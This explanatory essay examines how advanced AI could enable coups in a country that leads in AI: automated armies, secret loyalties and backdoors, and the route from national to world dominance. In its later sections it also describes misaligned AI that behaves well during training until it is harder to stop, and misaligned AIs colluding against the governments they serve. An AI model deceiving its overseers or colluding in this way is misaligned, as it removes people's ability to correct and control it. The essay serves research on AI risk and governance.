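# The risk of a coup in a country that leads in AI, and how slower takeoff affects it

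## What a coup needs, and why AI raises the question again

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state or close to it. Coups have succeeded more than two hundred times since 1950, though hardly ever in an established democracy. Whoever attempts one needs soldiers to take part or at least stand aside, and afterwards needs officials and workers to keep the country running for its new rulers.

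In 2025 three researchers argued that advanced AI could end a plotter's dependence on other people by doing much of the work that the plotter now has to persuade them to do. The stakes would be highest in the country that leads the world in AI, because whoever took over its government would also take over its lead. Part of the debate is about whether more gradual AI development would make such a coup less likely.

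### Military coups, executive coups and backsliding

In a military coup, part of the armed forces moves against the sitting government. The change is abrupt and can usually be dated. In an executive coup, which political scientists also call a self-coup or *autogolpe*, a sitting head of government, such as a president or prime minister, removes the checks on his or her own power. This usually happens through backsliding, the gradual weakening of courts, legislature, press and elections. Backsliding often stops short of an executive coup, and while it is going on nobody can be sure whether it will lead to one.

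Venezuela went all the way from democracy to authoritarian rule, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI-strategy institute Forethought, uses it as his main example in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* on AXRP. The country had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades when Hugo Chávez, an army officer, attempted a military coup against its president in 1992. The coup failed, and Chávez went to prison for two years. In 1998 he won the presidency in a free election, and a new constitution strengthened his office in 1999. His opponents removed him in a coup in 2002, but loyal troops restored him two days later. In 2004 his majority in the legislature enlarged the supreme court and filled the new seats with supporters. After Chávez died in 2013, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, continued to weaken the checks on the presidency. The opposition won the legislature in 2015,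 but the court struck down its acts, and in 2017 a new assembly of government supporters took over the legislature's powers.

By 2020 most observers regarded Venezuela as authoritarian, but it is hard to say when the coup happened. The events of 2017 are a good candidate, though someone could reasonably pick an earlier year, and Davidson calls the concept fuzzy. This vagueness helps the person seizing power, because soldiers, judges and civil servants who would refuse to join an open coup may go along with a dozen steps that each come with a legal argument.

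Hungary went part of the way after Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010 and, over the following years, weakened the checks on the government. Before 2026, Davidson cited the country as perhaps the best recent example of backsliding. Orbán then lost the 2026 election, and Péter Magyar took office as prime minister on 9 May with a majority large enough to change the constitution. According to OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), this majority let him move quickly against the system Orbán had built. Heitzer's *Ungarn* (2026) reports that by August he had driven Orbán loyalists from office, including the state president. The head of the Constitutional Court was also gone by the end of November, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

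Orbán's rule did not end in an executive coup, because after sixteen years voters could still remove the head of government, which is the most important check. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judged that the rebuilding of democracy was moving ahead despite some stumbles. But the powers Orbán gathered remain. Szijarto (2026), in *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?*, asks whether Magyar can bring himself to limit his own supermajority, and it is too early to know.

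### Why a minority of soldiers can win

A military coup often needs the support of far less than a majority of the military. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation based on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what that person expects everyone else to choose. He rejects the common views that a coup is like an election, which the more popular side wins, or like a battle, which the stronger side wins.

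Soldiers do not want to fire on their comrades or end up on the losing side, so when a coup begins, each commander is mostly trying to guess what the others will do. Plotters succeed if they make it look as though they have already won. This is why they have traditionally tried to seize the radio station first, and why few people die in coups. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause.

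Some invented numbers show how a small minority can prevail. Take an army of a hundred battalions, of which ten act and ninety wait in barracks. Suppose that most of the ninety commanders prefer the old government. Together they would win easily, at nine to one, but none of them can see what the other eighty-nine will do. Say that a commander values resisting a coup that then fails at +1, resisting a coup that succeeds at −4 (prison, or worse), and waiting at 0. If *p* is the chance that the coup fails, resisting is worth

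*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. A commander who thinks the coup has a 70 percent chance of failing will therefore still wait. If the others reason in the same way, all ninety wait, and the coup succeeds with the active support of a tenth of the army and against the wishes of most of the rest.

If the same ninety commanders learned early on that a few units were resisting, their estimates of *p* would rise past 0.8, more would join the resistance, and the coup would collapse. The game has two stable outcomes, and the commanders' preferences are the same in both. Davidson, who uses the one-tenth figure on AXRP, notes that the plotters are outgunned if the loyal majority knows it is a majority. The same logic protects governments in ordinary times. Soldiers may hate a regime and still defend it because each expects the others to.

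In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz objects that Singh gives too much weight to control of information. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 still failed after taking over the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a major newspaper. In Ghana in 1967 the plotters controlled the message, but the coup failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Rabinowitz also suspects that legitimacy comes first, and that a plotter's announcement may be believable because the government is unpopular. Singh's partial answer is that the content of the message matters as well as control of the broadcast. Chávez's 1992 attempt had wide support, but Singh argues that it failed because the plotters garbled their announcement.

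The Turkish case seems to me­ager help to either side.

Turkey's 2016 coup attempt gives neither of them much support, because President Erdoğan reached the public by phone on live television that night. The plotters held studios but never made their victory look certain. Rabinowitz's criticism therefore counts against a simple rule about broadcasting much more than against the claim that expectations decide the outcome.

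Coup leaders who win over the army still need government staff to keep working, because soldiers who occupy a ministry cannot do everyone's job. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because dissatisfaction had spread so widely that the country no longer functioned.

### How often coups happen

The standard count of coups comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they count it as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They exclude foreign invasions and popular uprisings. They also exclude plots and rumors, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. They count 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded.

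| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 49.7% |

Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have declined since, although 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. A later tally of the same dataset, in *coups and regimes*, has 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. The tally covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there were about 4 attempts per 100 country-years. These totals will change again. Powell added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

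The success rate of one half depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 percent if the conspiracies are left out and 41 percent if they are included. Many other conspiracies were surely never discovered.

The 4 percent figure is an even worse guide to any particular country. Eleven countries account for nearly a third of all the attempts in the later tally, with Bolivia (23) and Argentina (20) at the top. Established democracies have few. Powell and Thyne's article gives no rate for democracies because it sorts cases by region rather than type of government, and Europe's 12 attempts are only a hint, since dictatorships ruled much of the continent for part of the period. But Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought also conclude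 that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. Their explanation, which fits Singh's theory well, is that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter has to overcome both the loyalty and the expectation.

These figures exclude executive coups. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their candidate list because the executive was the one seizing power. Venezuela, for example, appears in the later tally with 13 attempts and no successes, although its democracy is gone. The low numbers for military coups are good evidence that soldiers in established democracies do not seize power, but they are little evidence about what an elected leader can do over fifteen years. Davidson thinks that democracies have lately looked much weaker against power grabs by elected leaders.

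### Where the AI question comes from

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the AI version of the problem in April 2025, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They were not writing about the chatbots of that spring. Their subject is AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They name three risk factors:

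- **Singular loyalty:** developers or officials openly build AI to obey one person or a small group above the law, so that a leader no longer has to win over soldiers and civil servants.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone covertly builds AI to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone.
- **Exclusive access:** only a few people can use the most capable AI, which gives them better plans, weapons and hacking tools than anyone who might oppose them.

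Each of these removes the need for a kind of cooperation that coups have required until now. The commanders in Singh's game hesitate, guess and sometimes refuse, but automated soldiers would do whatever their designers had decided in advance. A government that could run its ministries with AI would also have less to fear from the kind of widespread refusal to cooperate that wore down the soldiers in Ghana.

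The argument is a forecast. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the scenarios in the report are illustrations with invented characters. There is good historical evidence that plotters need other people's help and that people often refuse it. But the argument also depends on how capable AI becomes and on whether governments and armies hand it enough of their work, and the evidence for that part is much weaker.

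### A coup by people, or a takeover by AI

Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with a different danger, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and take power from humanity. The usual remedy is alignment, which means making AI reliably do what the people directing it intend. Alignment does not prevent a coup, because an aligned system would help the person directing it even if that person intended to seize power.

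Failed alignment does not rule out a coup either. A leader would hesitate to give an army to an AI that was visibly unreliable, but could easily trust one that only seemed obedient, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most. Forethought expects that a coup using such an AI might succeed for a while, until the AI removed the new ruler.

On AXRP, Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as "maybe" the second most important danger, behind AI takeover. He argues that an extra hour of work is still better spent on coups, because so few people study them. He also ranks coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens, because very few people want to kill everyone, while a great many want more power, and some of those people will be running AI companies and governments. He admits that he has not thought about the comparison with pathogens in depth.

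One objection to preventing coups is that it might do harm, since a coup could end the race that makes misaligned AI likely, and rule by one person may be less bad than rule by a misaligned AI. The weak point is the assumption that a coup would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Someone attempting a coup with AI has to trust it with force when few humans are willing to help supervise it, which is about the best opportunity a misaligned system could get to take power. The objection is still a reason to check any safeguard against one danger for its effect on the other.

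### Dominance, timelines and takeoff

A coup in a country with ordinary power mainly harms that country. The harm could spread further if the country had AI dominance, a lead in AI large enough to overpower or outproduce all others. Forethought's report names the United States as the current leader and China as a possible later one, and warns that people who seized the leading state might go on to control the rest of the world.

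Timing partly determines whether such a lead appears and how much warning anyone gets. *Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as matching the best human AI researchers. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A slower takeoff takes years or decades instead of months.

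If AI first matches the best human researchers in 2045 and becomes superintelligent six months later, it arrives late but takes off fast. Legislatures would have had almost twenty years to prepare, but the dangerous period would end before most of them could pass a law. If AI reaches the same human level in 2028 but does not become superintelligent until 2043, it arrives early and takes off slowly. There would be hardly any time to prepare, but there would then be fifteen years to notice mistakes, hold elections and change the rules. A patient head of government could also use those years to do what Chávez and Maduro did.

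## How one country could gain AI dominance, and what a coup there would win

No country has anything close to AI dominance today. The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours says in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. To gain dominance, a country could automate AI research, grow its economy until it outproduced everyone else's, build weapons that nobody could counter, or deny its rivals the chips they need. Success at one of these would help with the others, and most accounts begin with automating research.

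### AI that does AI research

In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson estimates that perhaps a thousand top researchers now drive progress in AI algorithms. Once AI could do their job, the leading developer might have millions of automated researchers. These would design better AI, which would then do better research.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. At the time, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms added a factor of 3, and improvements after the main training run added another 3, which together were equivalent to computing power growing more than thirtyfold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In their simple model, a century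 of technological progress in ten years requires about 1,000 times as much research effort, which they raise to 10,000 times to allow for delays from experiments and equipment. Their most cautious projection is that AI research effort would grow ten billion times in the decade after AI matched human researchers, so the projection could be far too high and the growth would still exceed what the model requires.

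If one country got this help well before the others, it would pull ahead, and the size of its lead would depend on the speed of takeoff. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that such a lead would keep growing until the leader had overwhelming power over everyone else.

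Experts disagreed in late 2026 about how close this was. In a September discussion with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, JS Denain of Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, did not think the data OpenAI and Anthropic had published were strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on the company's coding agent every month, though some of that might only be a switch from other tools. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, pointed to newer assessments suggesting shorter timelines.

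### An economy that outgrows the rest

A country could also become dominant without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) covers this possibility most fully, though its author calls the post speculative and tentative.

In recent history, economies have doubled about every thirty years. When two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so an economy eight times the size of another remains eight times its size. AI and robots that could replace human workers would change this. A country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought uses the equation

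*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is the strength of the feedback. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment equals *k* times output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. As an illustration, let *k* be 0.02 per year, and let country A start with an output of 2 and country B with 1:

| Year | Output of A | Growth rate of A | Output of B | Growth rate of B | A's share of the total |
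|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4% | 1.0 | 2% | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7% | 1.25 | 2.5% | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 20% | 1.7 | 3.3% | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 100% | 1.9 | 3.8% | 96% |

In year 25 the formula gives A an infinite output, so it can only describe the period before energy or materials run short.

The table does not account for trade. Countries that trade freely grow like one larger economy, so the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world on its own. The countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and grow faster. Under this model, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

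Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly become dominant, citing the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (The factor has to apply to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, since eight times the current 25 percent share would be 200 percent. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 73 percent of world output.) One precedent is weak evidence, especially since Britain started with a much smaller share.

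Davidson gave a second argument on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of world GDP goes to workers as wages, and if American companies owned the AI that replaced those workers, much of this money would go to them. Davidson would be "very surprised" if that did not lift the United States above 50 percent of world GDP. That looks less certain than he suggests. He puts China well ahead in robots, so the United States could count only on the wages for mental work, which he puts at 30 to 50 percent of world GDP. At the lower figure, if workers outside the United States earn three quarters of those wages, capturing all of their share would add 22.5 points and bring the country to 47.5 percent, just short of half. At the higher figure, the United States would easily pass 50 percent, but only if American companies charged as much for the work as people had earned for it. Competition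 between those companies would push prices down and leave part of the gain with customers abroad.

How quickly all this could happen depends on machines as well as software. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a robot that costs $100,000 and, because it hardly ever stops, does the work of about five employees who each earn $50,000 a year. Even with running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in less than six months. They therefore think that industrial output could come to double every few years or even every few months. They add that authoritarian countries might grow fastest because they can reinvest more of what they produce, so the country that leads in AI research may not win the industrial race.

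The argument could fail in several places. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges, and if they are right, the runaway growth that the argument depends on won't happen. No country is self-sufficient either. The United States would struggle to make advanced chips without the Dutch company ASML, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half after the shock, and that a few weeks of slower growth might seem a very small loss if the economy was going to double every year or even every week. Decoupling gradually would mean a smaller loss. The economic reasoning seems right, though voters would have to accept the loss before they saw any benefit.

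### New weapons and withheld chips

Amadori and colleagues write that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to provide weapons such as large coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine mutual deterrence. A country with such weapons could easily neutralise its rivals, or use the threat alone to make them close their AI programmes, leaving nobody to catch up. Economic growth would add to this advantage, because a country with a hundred times the industry could build far more of any weapon, including existing types.

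The United States already restricts its rivals' access to chips. A rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences and aims to keep Chinese companies from using large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Forethought thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies, who together have more than half of world GDP, to extend such controls.

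That would be dominance by a bloc. A coup in the bloc's leading country would win less, because the new rulers would face allies who had their own AI and ran parts of the chip supply chain.

### If a company pulls ahead

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a related argument about companies. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to patch the software flaws that AI finds, spot AI-run fraud and guard against autonomous drones. This defence works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company that is a few months ahead at the right moment could end up with systems far more powerful than any others, and the public might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude" (Anthropic's AI model).

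The company could then use its position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the army and the police, who would depend on it completely. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, this would be like having a government staffed by foreign double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened even the American military. Cotra finds this second option plausible if takeoff is fast.

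Forethought rates a company's chances lower than a country's. It calculates that to outgrow the world, a company would have to turn $1 trillion of machinery into more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns before a competitor caught up. If the company had nine months, it would have to double its machinery every month. Forethought first thought this unlikely but has since called it more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software comes first. Politics is also an obstacle, because a government can watch a company on its territory and take it over, as Forethought points out in its work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

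Cotra's argument about dependence applies almost unchanged to states. If one country's AI were far ahead, others would have to choose between weak defences of their own and defences bought from the country they feared. The political obstacle largely disappears, because no higher authority can take over a state that goes too far, and only other states can stop it. But a country is harder to coordinate than a company, and its own businesses may give its lead away.

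### Copying, deterrence and sabotage

Countries that lag can copy, which is much easier than inventing. Japan and China caught up quickly during the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Forethought finds this a fairly convincing objection to the idea that one country could gain dominance.

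Copying could get even harder to prevent as AI improves, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn the most by selling its services to manufacturers abroad, for instance by helping German firms design robots to build in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, shut out friendly democracies and leave its own citizens poorer than they could have been. Forethought doubts that the United States, as it is now, could organise such an effort.

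After a coup, rulers who controlled the government and much of the economy through obedient AI could block the sales regardless of what companies and voters wanted. Forethought names a coup as one of the few ways the United States might come to make the effort at all. A coup could therefore happen while a country's lead is strong but still temporary, and the new rulers could then turn that lead into dominance.

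Nuclear weapons are a different kind of obstacle, because a country that has fallen behind economically can still destroy an attacker's cities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and automated factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. But a handful of surviving warheads is enough to deter most governments, so the defence would have to work almost perfectly the first time, against an opponent who had watched it being built and had time to adapt. Superintelligence may be able to do this, but the claim is about weapons that nobody has built, and it is weaker than the claim about research. Deterrence protects a rival from invasion, but it does not stop the rival from falling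 behind, and it does not protect people in the leading country.

Rivals could also act before the lead became decisive. Forethought mentions threats of war and the withholding of essential chipmaking components, either of which might force the leader to share its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Rivals could also steal the weights or attack the leader's facilities. Such threats would work better against a single country than against a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain. Rivals would also have to recognise the danger in time, and after a fast takeoff they might have only months to agree on what was happening.

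### The gaps in late 2026

Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

According to figures Epoch AI published around the start of 2026, American companies had built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Other measures showed China gaining ground during 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the performance gap was 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state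 newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. These percentages are differences in test performance and can't be converted directly into months.

In November the trend seemed to turn. The Chinese developer Z.AI missed its planned date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Its competitor Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost access to computing power abroad. Both details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Business Times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. A gap of that size would still be ordinary compared with the past three years.

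It therefore matters how much of China's progress depends on American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on them, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also see other causes, including greater efficiency. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. If a large share comes from the United States, today's gap understates the lead the United States could have after closing those channels.

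The small gaps are good evidence that no country is dominant now. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the research route requires only a small lead when AI takes over AI research. Public comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies haven't released.

### How dominance changes the risk of a coup

When a government takes power illegally today, other countries can refuse to recognise it, cut off trade, shelter its opponents or, in rare cases, send troops. Some of these measures fail, but plotters have to take them into account, and so do the officers and officials deciding whether to go along. The rulers of a country with AI dominance could ignore all of them. Sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them more than their target, and no foreign army could intervene.

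The prize would also be far larger, though that may not lead more people to plot a coup. Davidson said on The Cognitive Revolution that he would be very surprised if anyone was planning one now. He described a slower process in which ambitious people want to lead the most important project, then want to protect it from others who might misuse it. Each step looks reasonable to the person taking it, but in history this process has often ended with one person in complete control. If Davidson is right, dominance raises the risk mainly by giving people who already hold power a stronger reason to keep it.

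Amadori and colleagues warn that a state that wins the AI race may not stay stable, especially if it is a democracy. Whoever controls a superintelligent system could override any political or military authority. They call this a "snap coup". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden means of control that an engineer or a hacker puts into the system. If a foreign government were behind the hack, the result would be closer to a conquest than a coup. The group in control would be too strong for elections or courts to restrain.

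The warning is a single paragraph, and two of its four references are to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, so it adds little independent support. Whether the change would be as sudden as "snap" suggests also depends on how much control the country has already handed over to AI. Power could change hands overnight if an AI system already ran the army and the ministries. Whoever controlled a system that only gave advice would first have to use it to win people over or build new weapons.

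Dominance could lower the risk of a coup in one respect. Davidson expects a head of government who wants a personally loyal robot army to cite international tension to justify it, and a country without serious rivals would face less tension. The most dangerous time may therefore be during the race for dominance, when the lead is large enough to be worth seizing and the foreign threat is still believable.

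### From one country to the world

Whoever seized the leading country might go on to control the world, though not automatically. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how this could happen. By default, whoever runs the project that built the AI would decide whose instructions it obeys when its rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. If the AI then quickly became superintelligent, the same people could automate most of the economy, raise an army and disarm other powers, perhaps without bloodshed. They could also prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. For a time, they would determine what happened to everyone, and could choose whether to share power.

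Forethought presents this as one possibility among several. It becomes more likely if AI improves faster, if the improvement lasts longer, and if the project depends less on outsiders for chips or equipment. If progress stalls early, a coup would leave its leaders with one rich and powerful country and worried neighbours, which would be a disaster similar to ones that have happened before.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the solar system would have far more resources than Earth has. Without new resources, a leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others could then catch up by copying, but they could not catch up if the leader had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system. Forethought leaves open whether a leader with a smaller share of output,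 such as 60 percent, could seize nearly everything or only a matching share.

### Would such a regime last?

Dictators stay vulnerable after they take power because they still need generals, officials and workers to cooperate. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson stresses that AI ends this need only when it can fully replace these people, not just assist them. An author on the forum LessWrong writes in *Extreme power concentration* that AI could make states more stable and more totalitarian than any before.

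Succession is another weak point of personal rule. Naming a strong heir gives a dictator a rival, but without one his death sets off a fight for power. AI could greatly reduce this problem. Medical progress made with AI might lengthen the ruler's life considerably, and after his death the AI could continue to enforce his instructions, so an heir would not have to win the army's loyalty again. The AI also would not stop following the cause, the way the second generation of a revolutionary movement often does.

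The first of these arguments is stronger than the second. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, it follows almost directly that the ruler needs fewer of them. But for AI to enforce a ruler's instructions over centuries, the instructions would have to cover situations that nobody had imagined, and each generation of AI would have to pass them on unchanged to the next. If several people took power together, they would also have to agree on whose orders counted after they fell out. So a regime could survive every threat that has brought down dictators so far and still fail because of its own AI.

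### If the rulers' AI has other goals

Everything so far assumes that the AI does what its owners want. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine. Proponents of both largely agree that progress will be fast and that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, but proponents of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of it. If they are right, the leaders of a successful coup would lose control too.

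The plotters might have no warning that their AI was misaligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that a misaligned AI could behave well throughout training and for some time afterwards, because it would gain more by waiting until it was harder to stop. They also cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, leading to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Dominance would increase the danger, because rulers who had disarmed every other country would have no rival government with comparable AI that might notice the problem and be able to help them resist.

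A balance of power between states might not prevent it either. Developers in different countries train their systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra considers a case in which the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries are both severely misaligned. Even with different goals, the two might find it worthwhile to cooperate against the governments they were supposed to serve.

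## Automated forces: a coup without soldiers' consent

A ruler who wants to use an army against the country's own institutions relies on people who may not carry out the order. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners told the KGB's Alpha commandos to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In February 1986, President Marcos of the Philippines sent helicopter crews against a rebel camp in Manila, where they landed and changed sides. Egypt's army announced in January 2011 that it would not use force against the crowds in Cairo, and President Mubarak resigned eleven days later.

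Soldiers who refuse a ruler's orders do not necessarily support democracy. Egypt's generals took power themselves when Mubarak left. Refusal restrains a ruler who cannot tell how far it will spread, but a single refusal may achieve little. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government jailed him and sent the army in under other commanders.

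The restraint is stronger in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal. Davidson says on AXRP that an American president who wanted soldiers' active help with an executive coup would be asking a great deal. He mentions the friction between Donald Trump and the military when Trump sought its help to deter protests.

### Rulers and their guards

In AD 193 Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. A force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one, but a weak force leaves the state open to its enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and Peter Feaver made a version of it central to research on civil-military relations in the 1990s.

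The measures rulers take to prevent coups are known as coup-proofing. James Quinlivan described the usual ones in a 1999 article on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The ruler gives key commands to relatives and members of his own sect or tribe, sets up a second armed force beside the regular army, and runs several security agencies that spy on the soldiers and on one another.

Erica De Bruin collected fifty years of data on security forces in 110 countries for her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She found that coups are less likely to succeed where presidential guards, militarised police or militias balance the army. But soldiers resent the rival force, and this can provoke new coup attempts, some of which grow into civil wars.

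Coup-proofing also tends to make an army worse at fighting. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge argues that Saddam Hussein's methods of controlling his officers hurt Iraq in its war with Iran, and that Iraqi forces fought better after the danger of defeat made him relax those controls.

In a 2015 article, R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev disputed the dilemma, arguing that a strong foreign enemy makes an army more loyal because officers who seized power would have to fight that enemy themselves. If they are right, a foreign threat gives a government with a human army some protection against a coup. A government with an army of machines would not have that protection, even though the foreign threat would be the best reason to buy the machines quickly.

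### Obedience set in software

A ruler has to keep earning soldiers' loyalty through pay, promotion, shared beliefs or fear. A fully autonomous robot would have its loyalties set in software before it entered service, and ten thousand others could run the same software. If the robots were loyal only to the ruler, the most capable weapons could also be the most obedient, which would free the ruler from the trade-off that hurt Saddam Hussein.

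People could still refuse, but far fewer would be in a position to, and they would have to do so much earlier. Davidson suggests on AXRP that the people best placed to interfere would be those who buy the systems and set up their software, more than the officers who command them. An engineer would have to refuse to write a line in a specification about whose orders the machine accepts, perhaps years before the point at which a soldier would refuse to fire on a crowd. Opponents could not simply respond with equally good AI, because the government would own the robots and decide what software ran on them.

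The check could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. According to Forethought, today's military AI is built only to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If the operators are removed and the design stays the same, nobody will have that responsibility. Davidson adds that there is no neutral default, because once a country has automated its army, the software will in effect determine which side the army takes in a constitutional crisis, whether or not the designers considered this.

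If machines replaced the ruler's human guards, the power to remove him would pass from the guards to anyone who could change the machines' software, such as a developer who had built in a secret loyalty or a hacker who had broken into it.

### A scenario in which nobody plans a coup

One of the hypothetical scenarios in Forethought's report begins with rising tension between a country and a rival power. Military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers. The head of government argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and there is immense pressure to deploy them quickly to avoid falling behind. The developers train the AI to follow both the law and the head of government, but do not make clear which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, in some circumstances it will carry out his illegal orders, including orders that help him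 seize power.

Suppose he later declares an emergency and orders the robots to keep legislators out of their building for their own protection. The speaker calls the order illegal, the justice ministry calls it legal, and no court has ruled. A human battalion commander might stall, call other officers or ask for the order in writing. The robots would do whatever their training happened to make more likely, and if they all ran the same software, they would probably all do the same thing.

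Forethought gives several reasons why military robots might still lack a rule to refuse illegal orders. People may not want a weapon that rejects orders when a superior insists they are legal. The machine may lack the information to judge whether they are. A leader could also use AI to write a legal justification good enough to get the machine to comply. Finally, buyers would worry that a robot that refused too readily could lose a real war.

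The least certain part of the scenario is whether robots will be able to replace soldiers. If they can, the rest is fairly plausible. A military buying robots in a hurry would test them against the enemy it expects to fight, and those tests would not show how the robots respond when the president gives an illegal order.

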